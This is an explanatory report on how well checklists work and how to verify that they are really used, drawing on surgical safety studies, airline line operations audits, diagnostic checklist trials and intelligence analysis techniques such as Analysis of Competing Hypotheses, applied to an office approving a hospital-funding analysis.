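*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared the 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed the checklist programme with 44 others. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others. The programme's much-quoted 22% reduction comes from the gap between these two changes. The death rate at the 14 hospitals fell by 16%, and the rest of the effect comes from the rise at the other hospitals, which may have been chance.

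Both groups had followed similar trends before the programme, which strengthens the comparison. But hospitals chose whether to join, and some dropped out or never started. A hospital that completes a twelve-step programme probably has determined managers and enough staff, which might lower deaths even without a checklist. Urbach and Dimick note that the state as a whole showed no fall in deaths.

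Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme, with local leaders, training, and charts in each theatre showing how often staff used it. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) examined 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation from 2000 to 2014. The death rate barely changed before the programme, then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing it. By 2014 the rate was 0.46%, compared with the 0.72% projected from the earlier trend. Patients who had no operation showed no such improvement.

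That last comparison helps rule out a general improvement in Scottish hospitals as the explanation, but not advances in surgery or anaesthesia over the same years. The programme also targeted infections and blood clots directly. Ramsay and colleagues accept that their data can't establish the cause.

The Scottish and Ontario figures look less contradictory than the headlines. The death rate in Ontario fell by 0.06 percentage points between two periods whose midpoints were nine months apart, about the same pace as in Scotland while the checklist was being introduced. The two studies counted deaths differently and covered different mixes of patients, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, part of the disagreement comes from the length of time compared, because a fall at this pace looks dramatic over three years but doesn't reach statistical significance over nine months. Neither result shows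 how much of the fall the checklist caused.

Pooling the studies doesn't solve this. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. In these, the WHO list was associated with about a quarter fewer deaths and between a quarter and a half fewer complications. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low", partly because of how they combined the results and handled publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and if studies are biased in the same direction, averaging them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. A new trial could help, but González Mariño considers randomised studies inadvisable because so many countries already use the list.

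The evidence suggests that the checklist reduces complications where hospitals introduce it with training and feedback, though probably by less than the early studies found. A modest reduction in deaths is plausible, but a halving is not, at least in hospitals that already follow most of the steps. Haynes helped write the eight-hospital, South Carolina and Scottish papers, so much of the favourable evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. In every favourable study, hospitals received more than a form and an order to complete it. A department that makes approvers fill in a review form and publishes the completion rates is taking the same approach as Ontario, not the approach used in the favourable studies.

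## Finding out whether a checklist was really used

Ontario's hospitals publish how often their surgical teams complete the checklist. For example, CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023) reports a rate between 97% and 100% for every half-year from 2013 to 2019. In 2016 the hospital recorded a completed checklist for all 7,548 of its operations. Figures like these could come from excellent teams or from staff who tick the box whatever happens in the room.

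### Five ways to measure use

Completed forms are the easiest evidence to collect, because staff fill them in anyway. But the person who fills one in is usually on the team whose work it describes. Turley and Brindle (2026) add in *Mining the Gap* that this person may also face outside pressure to report good compliance.

Researchers can also ask staff how they use the list. People forget, and they like to look conscientious, but staff may still be more candid in a survey than hospitals are in official reports. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, while a statewide survey suggested that its use was patchy. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore used trained staff to observe the checks at ten hospitals.

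An observer in the room can hear whether anyone says an item and see whether anyone checks it. However, teams can do better than usual when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect), and observers differ in what they record. In Poon, Zuckerman and colleagues' *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist* (2013), medical students watched 48 time-outs and nurses watched 145. Their results differed significantly on 10 of the 11 items. Differences between the operations could explain some of that, but Poon and colleagues warn that the choice of observer can skew an audit.

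Video lets several people rate the same event and replay it when they disagree. Staff may also stop noticing a camera that runs every day, though nobody can be sure that this happens. A camera misses whatever happens outside the room, and someone has to spend hours rating the footage.

The remaining source is the system log, which records when a user opened a file, ticked a box or changed a sentence. Logs have limited use in an operating theatre, where most of the work happens away from the computer, but they are more promising for document review.

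### The record and the recording

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of checklist records with what teams did, using video of 45 operations in one gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks in the patient's electronic record. Teams completed 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the researchers who watched the video.

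| Item | Ticked in the record | Completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 87% | 100% |
| Pulse oximeter working | 80% | 2% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Patient positioned correctly | 96% | 0% |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count* | 100% | 42% |
| Equipment problems* | 95% | 8% |

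*Share of operations with a sign-out: 42 in the records, 36 on video.

Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage, so the gap doesn't mean that staff left half the work undone. Staff checked the pulse oximeter silently, for example. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to show that none was missing when the surgeon closed the wound. Not mentioning the oximeter may do little harm if it works, but not mentioning blood loss is more serious because that item is meant to inform the rest of the team.

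Nurses also seem more likely to have ticked items in blocks than to have decided on each one. In 31 of the 45 records, they had ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items. In the other 14, they had left the same five of those 12 blank.

A Belgian team got almost the same result for 212 operations on blood vessels. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but video showed that they completed only 46.8% (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*). Each study covered a single centre, and both used the same commercial recording system, the OR Black Box, whose maker benefits from evidence that paperwork is unreliable.

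Studies without cameras have found similar results, however. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital. Staff there were confused about when to raise items and who should prompt them, according to a review, *Surgical checklists* (Treadwell, Lucas and Tsou, 2013). *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), which Levy also worked on, studied a children's hospital in Texas where overall rates of checklist use were acceptable. Observers watched 144 operations there before any attempt at improvement. The median team completed 4 of the 14 items due before the first cut, and no team completed all of them.

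Alberta hospitals reported nearly 100% use soon after introducing the surgical checklist. Observers then audited its use and found that teams had completed it properly in 41% of operations, according to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*.

Two honest reports of how often a checklist was used can differ widely, depending on whether they count every attempt or only complete checks. In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, Pickering and colleagues (2013) reported observations of 294 operations at five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87% of the operations and covered all the required information in 55% of those time-outs, or 48% of all operations.

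### Skipped items and wandering attention

Teams skip sign-out more than any other part. Teams in Pickering and colleagues' study attempted it in only 9% of operations. *Remote assessment of real-world surgical safety checklist performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2023) found a time-out in 98% of 7,243 recorded operations at seven North American centres, and a closing debrief in 62%. One likely reason, suggested in *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011), is that sign-out, unlike the other two pauses, isn't tied to a specific event in the patient's care.

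Even saying a checklist item aloud achieves little if nobody is listening. Møller and colleagues counted people as focused if they were paying attention and not doing something else, such as opening instruments, putting on gloves or using a phone. On average, 77% of those present were focused during the time-out and 66% during sign-out. The figure for sign-in was 86%, but the researchers measured it only when someone spoke the first item.

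By contrast, trained assessors who watched 565 time-outs and 309 sign-outs at five English hospitals reported that team members failed to pause or focus in more than 70% of cases. The two results may be compatible. If a nurse on a six-person team keeps unpacking instruments, 83% of the team is focused, but an assessor may still mark the whole case as a failure.

Rennie and colleagues had raters score each time-out for adherence to the items, communication, attitude and engagement, and engagement scored lowest. These methods all infer attention from behaviour, but a surgeon who stands still and looks at the speaker may be thinking about the next patient.

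### Line operations safety audits

Airlines have long used line operations safety audits (LOSA) to observe routine work. A trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the hazards that crews meet, the errors they make and how they deal with both. A U.S. Air Force brochure lists conditions that should make crews less inclined to perform for the observer: the observer takes no names, never observes training or test flights, and doesn't interview the crew afterwards, and the results can't lead to punishment. In the United States the audits are voluntary, and the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) lets airlines keep the results to themselves.

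IranAir's first audit found at least one crew error on 94% of flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the most common technical error involved cross-verification, in which one pilot checks the other's work. Berman counted about 15 departures from procedure per flight, but he included even tiny ones. Error counts from different audits are comparable only if the observers used the same threshold for recording an error.

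By 2013 the organisation that runs many of these audits had collected more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports that crews who deliberately departed from procedure, for instance by skipping a checklist, were two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors or mishandle hazards. Harder flights don't seem to explain this, because the average number of hazards was about the same regardless of how often crews broke the rules. But carelessness may cause both the deliberate departures and the errors. Observers who see a crew skip a checklist may also watch that crew more closely afterwards, and so record more of its errors.

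The FAA has extended the method to aircraft maintenance. Its list of common questions from staff includes whether the audit involves employees reporting on each other, and office staff would probably worry about that too.

### Does fuller use lead to better results?

In the Dutch study of SURPASS, a checklist covering a patient's whole surgical care, outcomes improved more where staff used the list more fully. This is weak evidence that the list itself produced the improvement, though Treadwell and colleagues take it as a reason for greater confidence. Well-run teams may both complete the list and have fewer complications anyway, and teams tend to skip lists in emergencies. A complication can also cause the gap in the checklist. If a patient starts bleeding heavily near the end of an operation, the team may rush them to intensive care without a sign-out.

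It would be more convincing to raise the level of use and see whether outcomes improve. In a study by Rogers and colleagues, the share of operations with every item completed rose from none to 61% after safety workshops, a redesigned list and report cards. In Alberta, monthly audits with feedback to each hospital raised proper completion from 41% to over 90% by 2014. But Rogers and colleagues measured adherence, not outcomes, and Alberta had published no figures showing better outcomes when Healthy Debate described its programme.

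Alberta's auditors also counted "good catches", cases where the list reminded a team of something it had missed, such as an allergy. In a review of 6,313 completed SURPASS checklists, 41% had detected at least one oversight, often a missing prescription or instruction. These catches show that staff were comparing the list with the patient's actual care, which ticks alone can't show. They don't show how much harm the list prevented, because somebody might have noticed some of the oversights anyway.

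### Comparing a review form with the log

An office can make the same comparison for documents, using the computer system's log in place of an observer. When the deputy director signs the form for the hospital-funding analysis, the log may show when she opened the draft, which pages she displayed, which source links she followed and what she changed.

| The form asserts | The log should show | Why the log may mislead |
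|---|---|---|
| "Read in full" | Every page displayed, for a plausible time | She read a printed copy, or left the file open during a call |
| "Figures verified" | The sources opened before she ticked the box | The analyst opened them under his own account |
| "Alternatives considered" | Perhaps a query or a change to that part of the text | Thinking leaves no trace |
| "Corrections made" | Differences between the draft and the signed version | The changes were only to punctuation |

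Some claims to have read everything can be rejected without checking the log. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, sixty pages take 100 minutes to read, and the reviewer has ninety. A form that requires her to state that she has read everything makes a false answer likely.

For the rest, a colleague outside the approval chain could draw 20 signed documents at random each quarter. For each ticked box, the colleague writes down what the approver must have done for the statement to be true, looks for traces of it in the log, and records the result as "consistent", "contradicted" or "can't tell". Before recording a contradiction, the colleague asks the approver about it, since she may have checked a figure by telephone. Where the log is consistent, the colleague opens a few of the sources to see whether they contain the figures.

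Logs are better at disproving a claim that someone did a check than at confirming it. If nobody opened a source by any route, nobody verified the figures against the sources, but someone who did open one may still have looked at the wrong table. Similarly, an approver who changes nothing in forty documents may be careless or may have had forty good drafts. The log doesn't show which, because it doesn't record how many errors the drafts contained.

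A sample of 20 forms is also small. If five conflict with the log, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 9% to 49%. Even if none do, the true share could be as high as 17%. A sample this size is enough to uncover a widespread habit but not to rank approvers.

Ranking would also encourage gaming. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety expert, considered gaming universal when he commented on the Ontario results, according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Approvers who know that the office counts opened sources can open each one for a second. If it counts minutes, they can leave the draft open while they do something else. The page number on which a figure appears is harder to fake if somebody occasionally checks it, although an AI assistant could supply the number without the approver reading the page.

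Airlines reduce the incentive to fake compliance by leaving out names and ruling out punishment. A department can adopt part of this approach by using the logs to find items on the form that nobody carries out, and reporting the results for the whole office. Anonymity is harder to provide when only one person signs the documents, but that person should at least know what the system records, who can see it and whether it could be used against her.

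## Prompting a second look at a judgement: diagnostic checklists

A doctor who mistakes heart failure for asthma may carry out every step of asthma treatment correctly, so a checklist of those steps won't catch the error.

Zwaan and Staal explain the difficulty in a 2020 review for AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Successful checklists prevent slips and lapses, in which someone has the right plan but forgets a step or marks the wrong limb. Diagnostic checklists mostly target errors of planning, in which the plan itself is wrong. These are harder to prevent, because whoever writes the checklist can't include the right answer for a patient they have never seen.

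### Two theories of error

*Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) extended the checklist from cockpits and operating theatres to diagnosis. Most diagnostic checklists since then have been either general or content lists.

A general list, also called a debiasing list, contains questions that fit any patient, such as "have I considered alternatives?" In theory, doctors rely on mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead them. A doctor may stick to her first impression (anchoring), or look for evidence that supports it and discount the rest (confirmation bias). A question at the right moment is supposed to interrupt this, on the assumption that she already knows enough to find the right diagnosis once she stops to think.

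One question may not suit every bias, however. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) recommends fairly simple remedies for anchoring, such as a delay before the final decision, and more demanding ones for confirmation bias, such as a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis.

A content list names specific things to look for. It might give the possible causes of breathlessness, with the commonly missed ones marked, or the features to check on an ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The theory is that doctors often go wrong because they never think of the right diagnosis. The diagnoses they have in mind also affect which questions they ask and which tests they order. A list can suggest a diagnosis they hadn't considered, but they may give even less thought to a disease that isn't on it.

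For the deputy director, "Have I considered alternatives?" would be a general item. A content item might be "Does the savings estimate include the cost of treating displaced patients at other hospitals?" She couldn't use that question to review a paper on water prices, but she can use it to decide where to look in this one.

Which kind of checklist should work better depends partly on why people make mistakes. Some medical researchers blame bias and others blame gaps in knowledge. A doctor who has never learned about a disease won't think of it by reflecting longer.

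### Four questions to slow a doctor down

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a general checklist in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. Its name, SLOW, is an instruction and a mnemonic for its prompts: Am I **s**ure, and why? What do the data **l**ack, and do they fit together? What if the **o**pposite were true? What is the **w**orst case, and what else could explain the symptoms?

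Medical students and doctors in Britain, Ireland and North America worked through ten short written cases online. O'Sullivan and Schofield had designed each case to trigger a particular bias. The software randomly assigned participants to work with or without SLOW, and those using SLOW had to complete its prompts after each case before going on.

On average, participants solved 2.8 of the ten cases with SLOW and 3.1 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about one case fewer with SLOW to about half a case more, so a large benefit is unlikely. But the trial had less statistical power than planned, because O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted about 168 participants and analysed fewer than 80. They recruited 300, but most dropped out early or gave unusable answers.

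SLOW didn't reliably slow participants down either. Those who used it took about 25 minutes in total and the others about 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some people clicked through the prompts to reach the next case, as the deputy director could with her twelve boxes.

Yet people liked the tool, so an office that judged SLOW by a staff survey would probably keep it. In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors thought aloud as they worked on the cases, 15 of them with SLOW. Many SLOW users went back to the beginning and saw the problem differently, and some made safer plans even when their diagnosis was no better. But they rarely changed an answer once they had given it.

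Studies of TWED, another general checklist, have had mixed results. Its letters stand for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors, such as tiredness or a chaotic ward. In one study, its users scored 18.5 out of 50 on five cases, compared with 12.5 for non-users, but a similar study with ten cases found no improvement. The review *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026) still presents TWED as a way to make doctors question their first diagnosis, while a veterinary review, *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026), concludes that many debiasing methods have little or no effect on accuracy.

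### The average gain

A small trial can easily miss a modest effect, which is one reason to pool studies. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. Removing three experiments in which people had trained with the tool beforehand made the results much more consistent.

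In the remaining 26, Staal and colleagues found an average gain in accuracy of 0.20 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. That would lift an average participant above about 58% of those working without a tool, or add 3 percentage points on a test where doctors' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. Staal and colleagues consider this small but clinically important. They could not identify anything that made some tools work better than others, so their analysis doesn't show whether general or content lists are better.

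In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at what the lists contain and found 25 distinct checklists, many of which nobody had formally evaluated. Of the fourteen studies that had measured diagnostic outcomes, seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. As with surgical checklists, studies with weaker designs had favourable results more often. Four of the five before-and-after studies were favourable, compared with only two of the six randomised trials.

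One of those two trials tested a content list for reading X-rays, and the list included commonly missed findings. On images with several abnormalities, clinicians detected 50.1% of the abnormalities with the list and 41.9% without it.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues also divided checklist items into two kinds. Task items are concrete actions for the clinician, such as calculating the heart rate from an ECG. Thinking items are about reasoning, such as pausing to consider bias or going through possible diagnoses. Lists with task items reduced errors in five of seven studies, and lists with thinking items did so in four of ten. Some lists had both. This suggests that concrete instructions work better, but the evidence is narrow, because Sibbald and colleagues ran four of the five studies in which lists with task items reduced errors, and three of those used the same ECG checklist.

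Direct comparisons of general and content lists are rare. Zwaan and Staal's review for AHRQ describes two. Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students easy and difficult written cases. The content list improved accuracy on the difficult cases, but the general list didn't improve it on either kind. On easy cases, the students did worse with a checklist than without one. Sibbald and colleagues compared the two kinds of list on ECGs, and neither improved performance significantly.

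### Six breathless patients

The disagreement could arise partly because some content lists include the right answer and others don't. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, all played on video by the same actor. The students could order any of 30 tests and had to interpret the results themselves. They then typed in a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

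Kämmer and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three groups. The 30 students in the control group gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 received a general prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before choosing. The other 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses.

The list came in two versions. One contained the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the other contained it for the remaining three. Differences in difficulty between the patients therefore can't explain the results. The students knew that the right diagnosis might not be on their list.

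| | No list or prompt | General prompt | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Student wrote down the right diagnosis as a possibility | not recorded | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Time per patient (min:sec) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

The general prompt made no reliable difference, perhaps because it didn't lead students to think of more diagnoses. Students who received it wrote down about four per patient, roughly as many as people in earlier studies had considered without any prompt.

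Students whose list contained the right diagnosis beat the control group by 26 percentage points. Those whose list omitted it were 6 points below the control group, but this could be chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, the gap was 3 points, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to 9 points better. Kämmer and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect only big effects.

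The second row of the table suggests how an incomplete list might do harm. Students with such a list wrote down the right diagnosis almost as often as those with only the prompt (66% of cases, compared with 69%), but they chose it as their final answer less often (43%, compared with 53%). If the second difference is not due to chance, the harm came mainly from students settling on another diagnosis, rather than failing to think of the right one.

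After adjustment, confidence was about 10 points higher with either version of the list than with none. Students whose list lacked the answer were therefore more confident than the control group but no more accurate, although they spent 81 seconds longer on each patient. They didn't order more tests, or more relevant ones. Lists may not always raise confidence. Dutch trainee family doctors who read ECGs with a general or a content list were no more confident than they had been a week earlier without one, though they were seeing the same ECGs for the second time.

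### How complete does a list have to be?

Whoever writes a diagnostic checklist can't know what the next patient will have, so the checklist's value depends on how often it includes the right diagnosis. This frequency is close to coverage as defined for documents, except that it counts all cases, including those the student would have got right without the checklist.

If *c* is the share of patients whose diagnosis is on the list, the raw averages from Berlin give:

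expected accuracy = 75% × *c* + 43% × (1 − *c*) = 43% + 32% × *c*

The control group scored 49%. A list matches that score when 32 × *c* equals 6, which means coverage of about 19%. Below that, the students would have done better with no list. To match the general prompt's score of 53%, coverage must be about 31%. At 50% coverage, the level in the experiment, expected accuracy is 59%.

For any list, the break-even coverage is the loss when the correct answer is missing, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain when it is listed. In Berlin, that was 6 / (6 + 26), or about 19%.

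The thresholds look low, and a sensible list of the common causes of breathlessness would probably meet them. But they are rough, and the adjusted differences lower them from 19% and 31% to 12% and 27%. The loss from an incomplete list is especially uncertain. If it is 15 points and the adjusted gain of 23 points holds, a list needs 39% coverage to do as well as no list. If an incomplete list does no harm, any coverage above zero helps.

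The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as coverage changes. The Berlin students had good reason to look beyond their list, because it lacked the answer half the time. A doctor whose list has contained the answer for the last twenty patients may stop looking beyond it, so the loss could grow as the list improves.

The calculation also assumes that the diagnoses on the list are as hard to make as those left off. Kämmer and colleagues ensured this by swapping the two halves, but an ordinary list is likely to include common diseases that doctors would often recognise anyway and to omit rare ones. Such a list could cover 80% of patients but a much smaller share of the mistakes. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious and leaves out the extra time.

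### Practising doctors and real patients

Most of this evidence comes from students and trainees working on written or simulated cases. According to AHRQ's review, such experiments may overestimate the benefit because they often use unusually complex cases and require participants to use the checklist every time, which doctors in a busy clinic may not do.

The few tests in real clinics are less encouraging. In a pilot trial at an American emergency department and same-day clinic, 14 physicians saw 100 patients. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, read out a list of possible causes of the patient's main symptom after examining them. They considered an average of 6.5 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 for the other physicians. Their average error rate was also lower, at 11.2% compared with 17.8%, but the trial recorded only 17 errors, so this difference could easily be chance. The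 list led a physician to correct a wrong diagnosis only once and never to abandon a right one.

*Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (2018) describes a trial run of a general prompt in primary care. Clinicians received an alert to pause and reconsider when a patient came back to urgent care within two weeks. They responded to 61% of 135 alerts, and 13% of the alerts led them to report some new action. The trial run had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how many of those actions they would have taken anyway, or whether the patients benefited.

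*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which software generated the list. The researchers found signs of a possible diagnostic problem in 18% of emergency patients, whether or not doctors had the software's suggestions.

Even a list with good coverage may not help. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) asked 31 practising paediatricians to read ten children's ECGs, five of which showed a condition that can cause sudden death. They randomly assigned 17 of the paediatricians to use a ten-item content list, which named four of the five conditions. Those doctors detected 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs and raised false alarms on about 17% of the others. The doctors without the list detected about 79% and raised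 false alarms on about 20%. The two groups were practically equal at telling the dangerous ECGs from the others, with a d′ of about 1.57 with the list and 1.65 without.

The study could have missed a small benefit, since Costa-Orvay and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 15 points. They suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the reader lacks expertise. One item on the paediatricians' checklist was to look for a delta wave, a slurred start to the heartbeat's main spike, which is little use to a doctor who can't recognise one. Similarly, a prompt to check a forecast for double-counted savings helps the deputy director only if she can follow the forecast.

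She would still do better to replace "Alternatives considered" with the specific errors found in earlier drafts. Her office can estimate what share of errors such a list covers by collecting, say, 40 that were discovered after sign-off and counting how many match an item on the list. If ten do, the list covers 25%, or less if the errors nobody noticed are of other kinds.

The deputy director can't use the Berlin thresholds to judge whether 25% is enough. Each patient in that experiment had one diagnosis, but a document can contain several errors, some of them not on the list. The students also had no time limit, whereas she has ninety minutes, and any time she spends on the listed errors leaves less for the others. Clearing every item may also make her more confident in the draft, even if its worst error isn't on the list.

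## Testing a draft against rival explanations: structured techniques in intelligence analysis

A list of possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of a disease she hadn't considered, but she still has to decide which one the patient has. Intelligence analysts face a similar decision when several explanations fit the same reports. Their employers have gone further than most hospitals in prescribing how to make that decision, using structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for laying out and testing an analyst's reasoning.

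These techniques were optional for American analysts until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people attributed partly to intelligence failures. Some of the evidence behind the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, whose claims about an Iraqi biological weapons programme were false (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). In 2004 a US law made the techniques compulsory in intelligence production, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*).

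The reforms aimed to reduce bias, especially confirmation bias. The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues where analysts want to leave an audit trail. A US government manual also calls ACH highly effective but cites no evidence. Mandel and colleagues say that agencies adopted most structured techniques because the techniques looked sensible and seemed better than nothing. Intelligence services also use devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the draft.

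### A matrix for falling admissions

Suppose the hospital-funding draft states that new community clinics have cut emergency admissions by 12%, and recommends closing beds. The analyst tests that explanation with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which has eight steps.

He begins by listing every explanation he can think of. One is the clinics, but hospitals may also have started recording short stays as outpatient visits, or patients may have gone to hospitals in the next region. He then lists the evidence and draws a matrix with the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows. He works across one row at a time, rating how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

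| Invented evidence | Clinics | Recording | Next region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded admissions fell by 12% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The fall began in the month the clinics opened | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| As many patients as before arrived by ambulance | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Many patients in a survey said they had used a clinic instead | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hospitals in the next region saw no extra patients | +1 | +1 | −2 |
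| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −5 |

In the fourth step he deletes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations, which here means the first row. In the fifth he adds up the negative ratings and ignores the positive ones. The clinics explanation ranks first because it has the least evidence against it.

The sixth step tests how much the ranking depends on a few critical items. Without the survey, the clinics and the recording change would tie at −1, so the analyst should find out who ran the survey and how. He then reports how likely each explanation is relative to the others. Finally, he names future signs that would change his mind, such as a jump in outpatient visits that last overnight.

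The rule to ignore positive ratings is meant to stop people from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer. Mandel and colleagues suspect that it misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. An explanation for one region's admissions, however, isn't a universal claim, and a single conflicting fact rarely disproves it.

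### What the count leaves out

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief in light of evidence. Under it, an explanation's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true.

Suppose the region has had ten sudden falls of this size before. Eight turned out to be changes in recording, one was due to better care outside hospital, and one happened because patients went elsewhere. That record gives the starting probabilities. To convert the matrix's ratings of the evidence into probabilities, let +1 mean that the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the explanation were true, −1 a 20% chance and −2 a 5% chance. The calculation also assumes that the four remaining pieces of evidence are independent of each other given any one explanation.

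| | Clinics | Recording | Next region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Probability of the evidence | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1024 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0256 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0004 |
| The two multiplied | 0.01024 | 0.02048 | 0.00004 |
| Final probability | 33% | 67% | 0.1% |

The evidence favours the clinics over the recording change by four to one, but the recording change started out eight times as likely, so it ends up twice as likely. ACH ranks the two the other way round. If all three explanations had started out equally likely, the clinics would have ended up with a probability of about 80%, and Bayes' rule and ACH would have given the same ranking.

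The analyst could add the past record to the matrix as another row, but ACH has no rule for how much it should count. If he rates it −1 for the clinics, that explanation ties with the recording change, and if he rates it −2, the recording change scores better.

Ignoring support can also distort the ranking when the starting probabilities are equal. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. A second hypothesis has one mild contradiction and almost no other evidence for or against it, so it scores −1 and ranks higher.

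The ratings are also loosely defined, so analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank the explanations differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five facts count mildly against explanation A and that three facts count somewhat more heavily against B. All three analysts rate each fact against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first uses −2 freely and gives it to all three of B's facts, so B totals −6 and A ranks first. The second gives two of B's facts −2 and the other −1, so the explanations tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and gives each of B's facts −1, so B totals −3 and ranks first.

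Another problem is double counting. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. Making the overlap more obvious worsened the error. In an office, two reports that rely on the same press release could fill two rows of a matrix and be counted twice.

### Checking the assumptions

A key assumptions check is simpler. The analyst writes down everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each assumption, he asks why he believes it, what could make it false and what would happen to the conclusion if it were.

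The draft about the clinics assumes that hospitals counted admissions the same way in both years, and that people who used a clinic would otherwise have needed a hospital bed. Once the first assumption is written down, someone can call a hospital and ask. The check gives no score, so it avoids the arithmetic problems of ACH, but it can't help with an assumption that nobody thinks to write down.

### Sixty pieces of evidence

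A much-cited test of ACH first appeared in a technical report, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), and Lehner and colleagues published it in a journal in 2008. In the test, 24 employees of a research company judged what had caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points among three possible causes. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The others filled one in at the end.

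Nobody has established the cause of the explosion, so the study couldn't measure accuracy. Cheikes and colleagues instead measured bias by checking whether people who favoured one cause rated the next round of evidence as more supportive of it. The correlation between favouring a cause and rating the evidence that way was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, which is not a reliable difference. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, again not a reliable difference.

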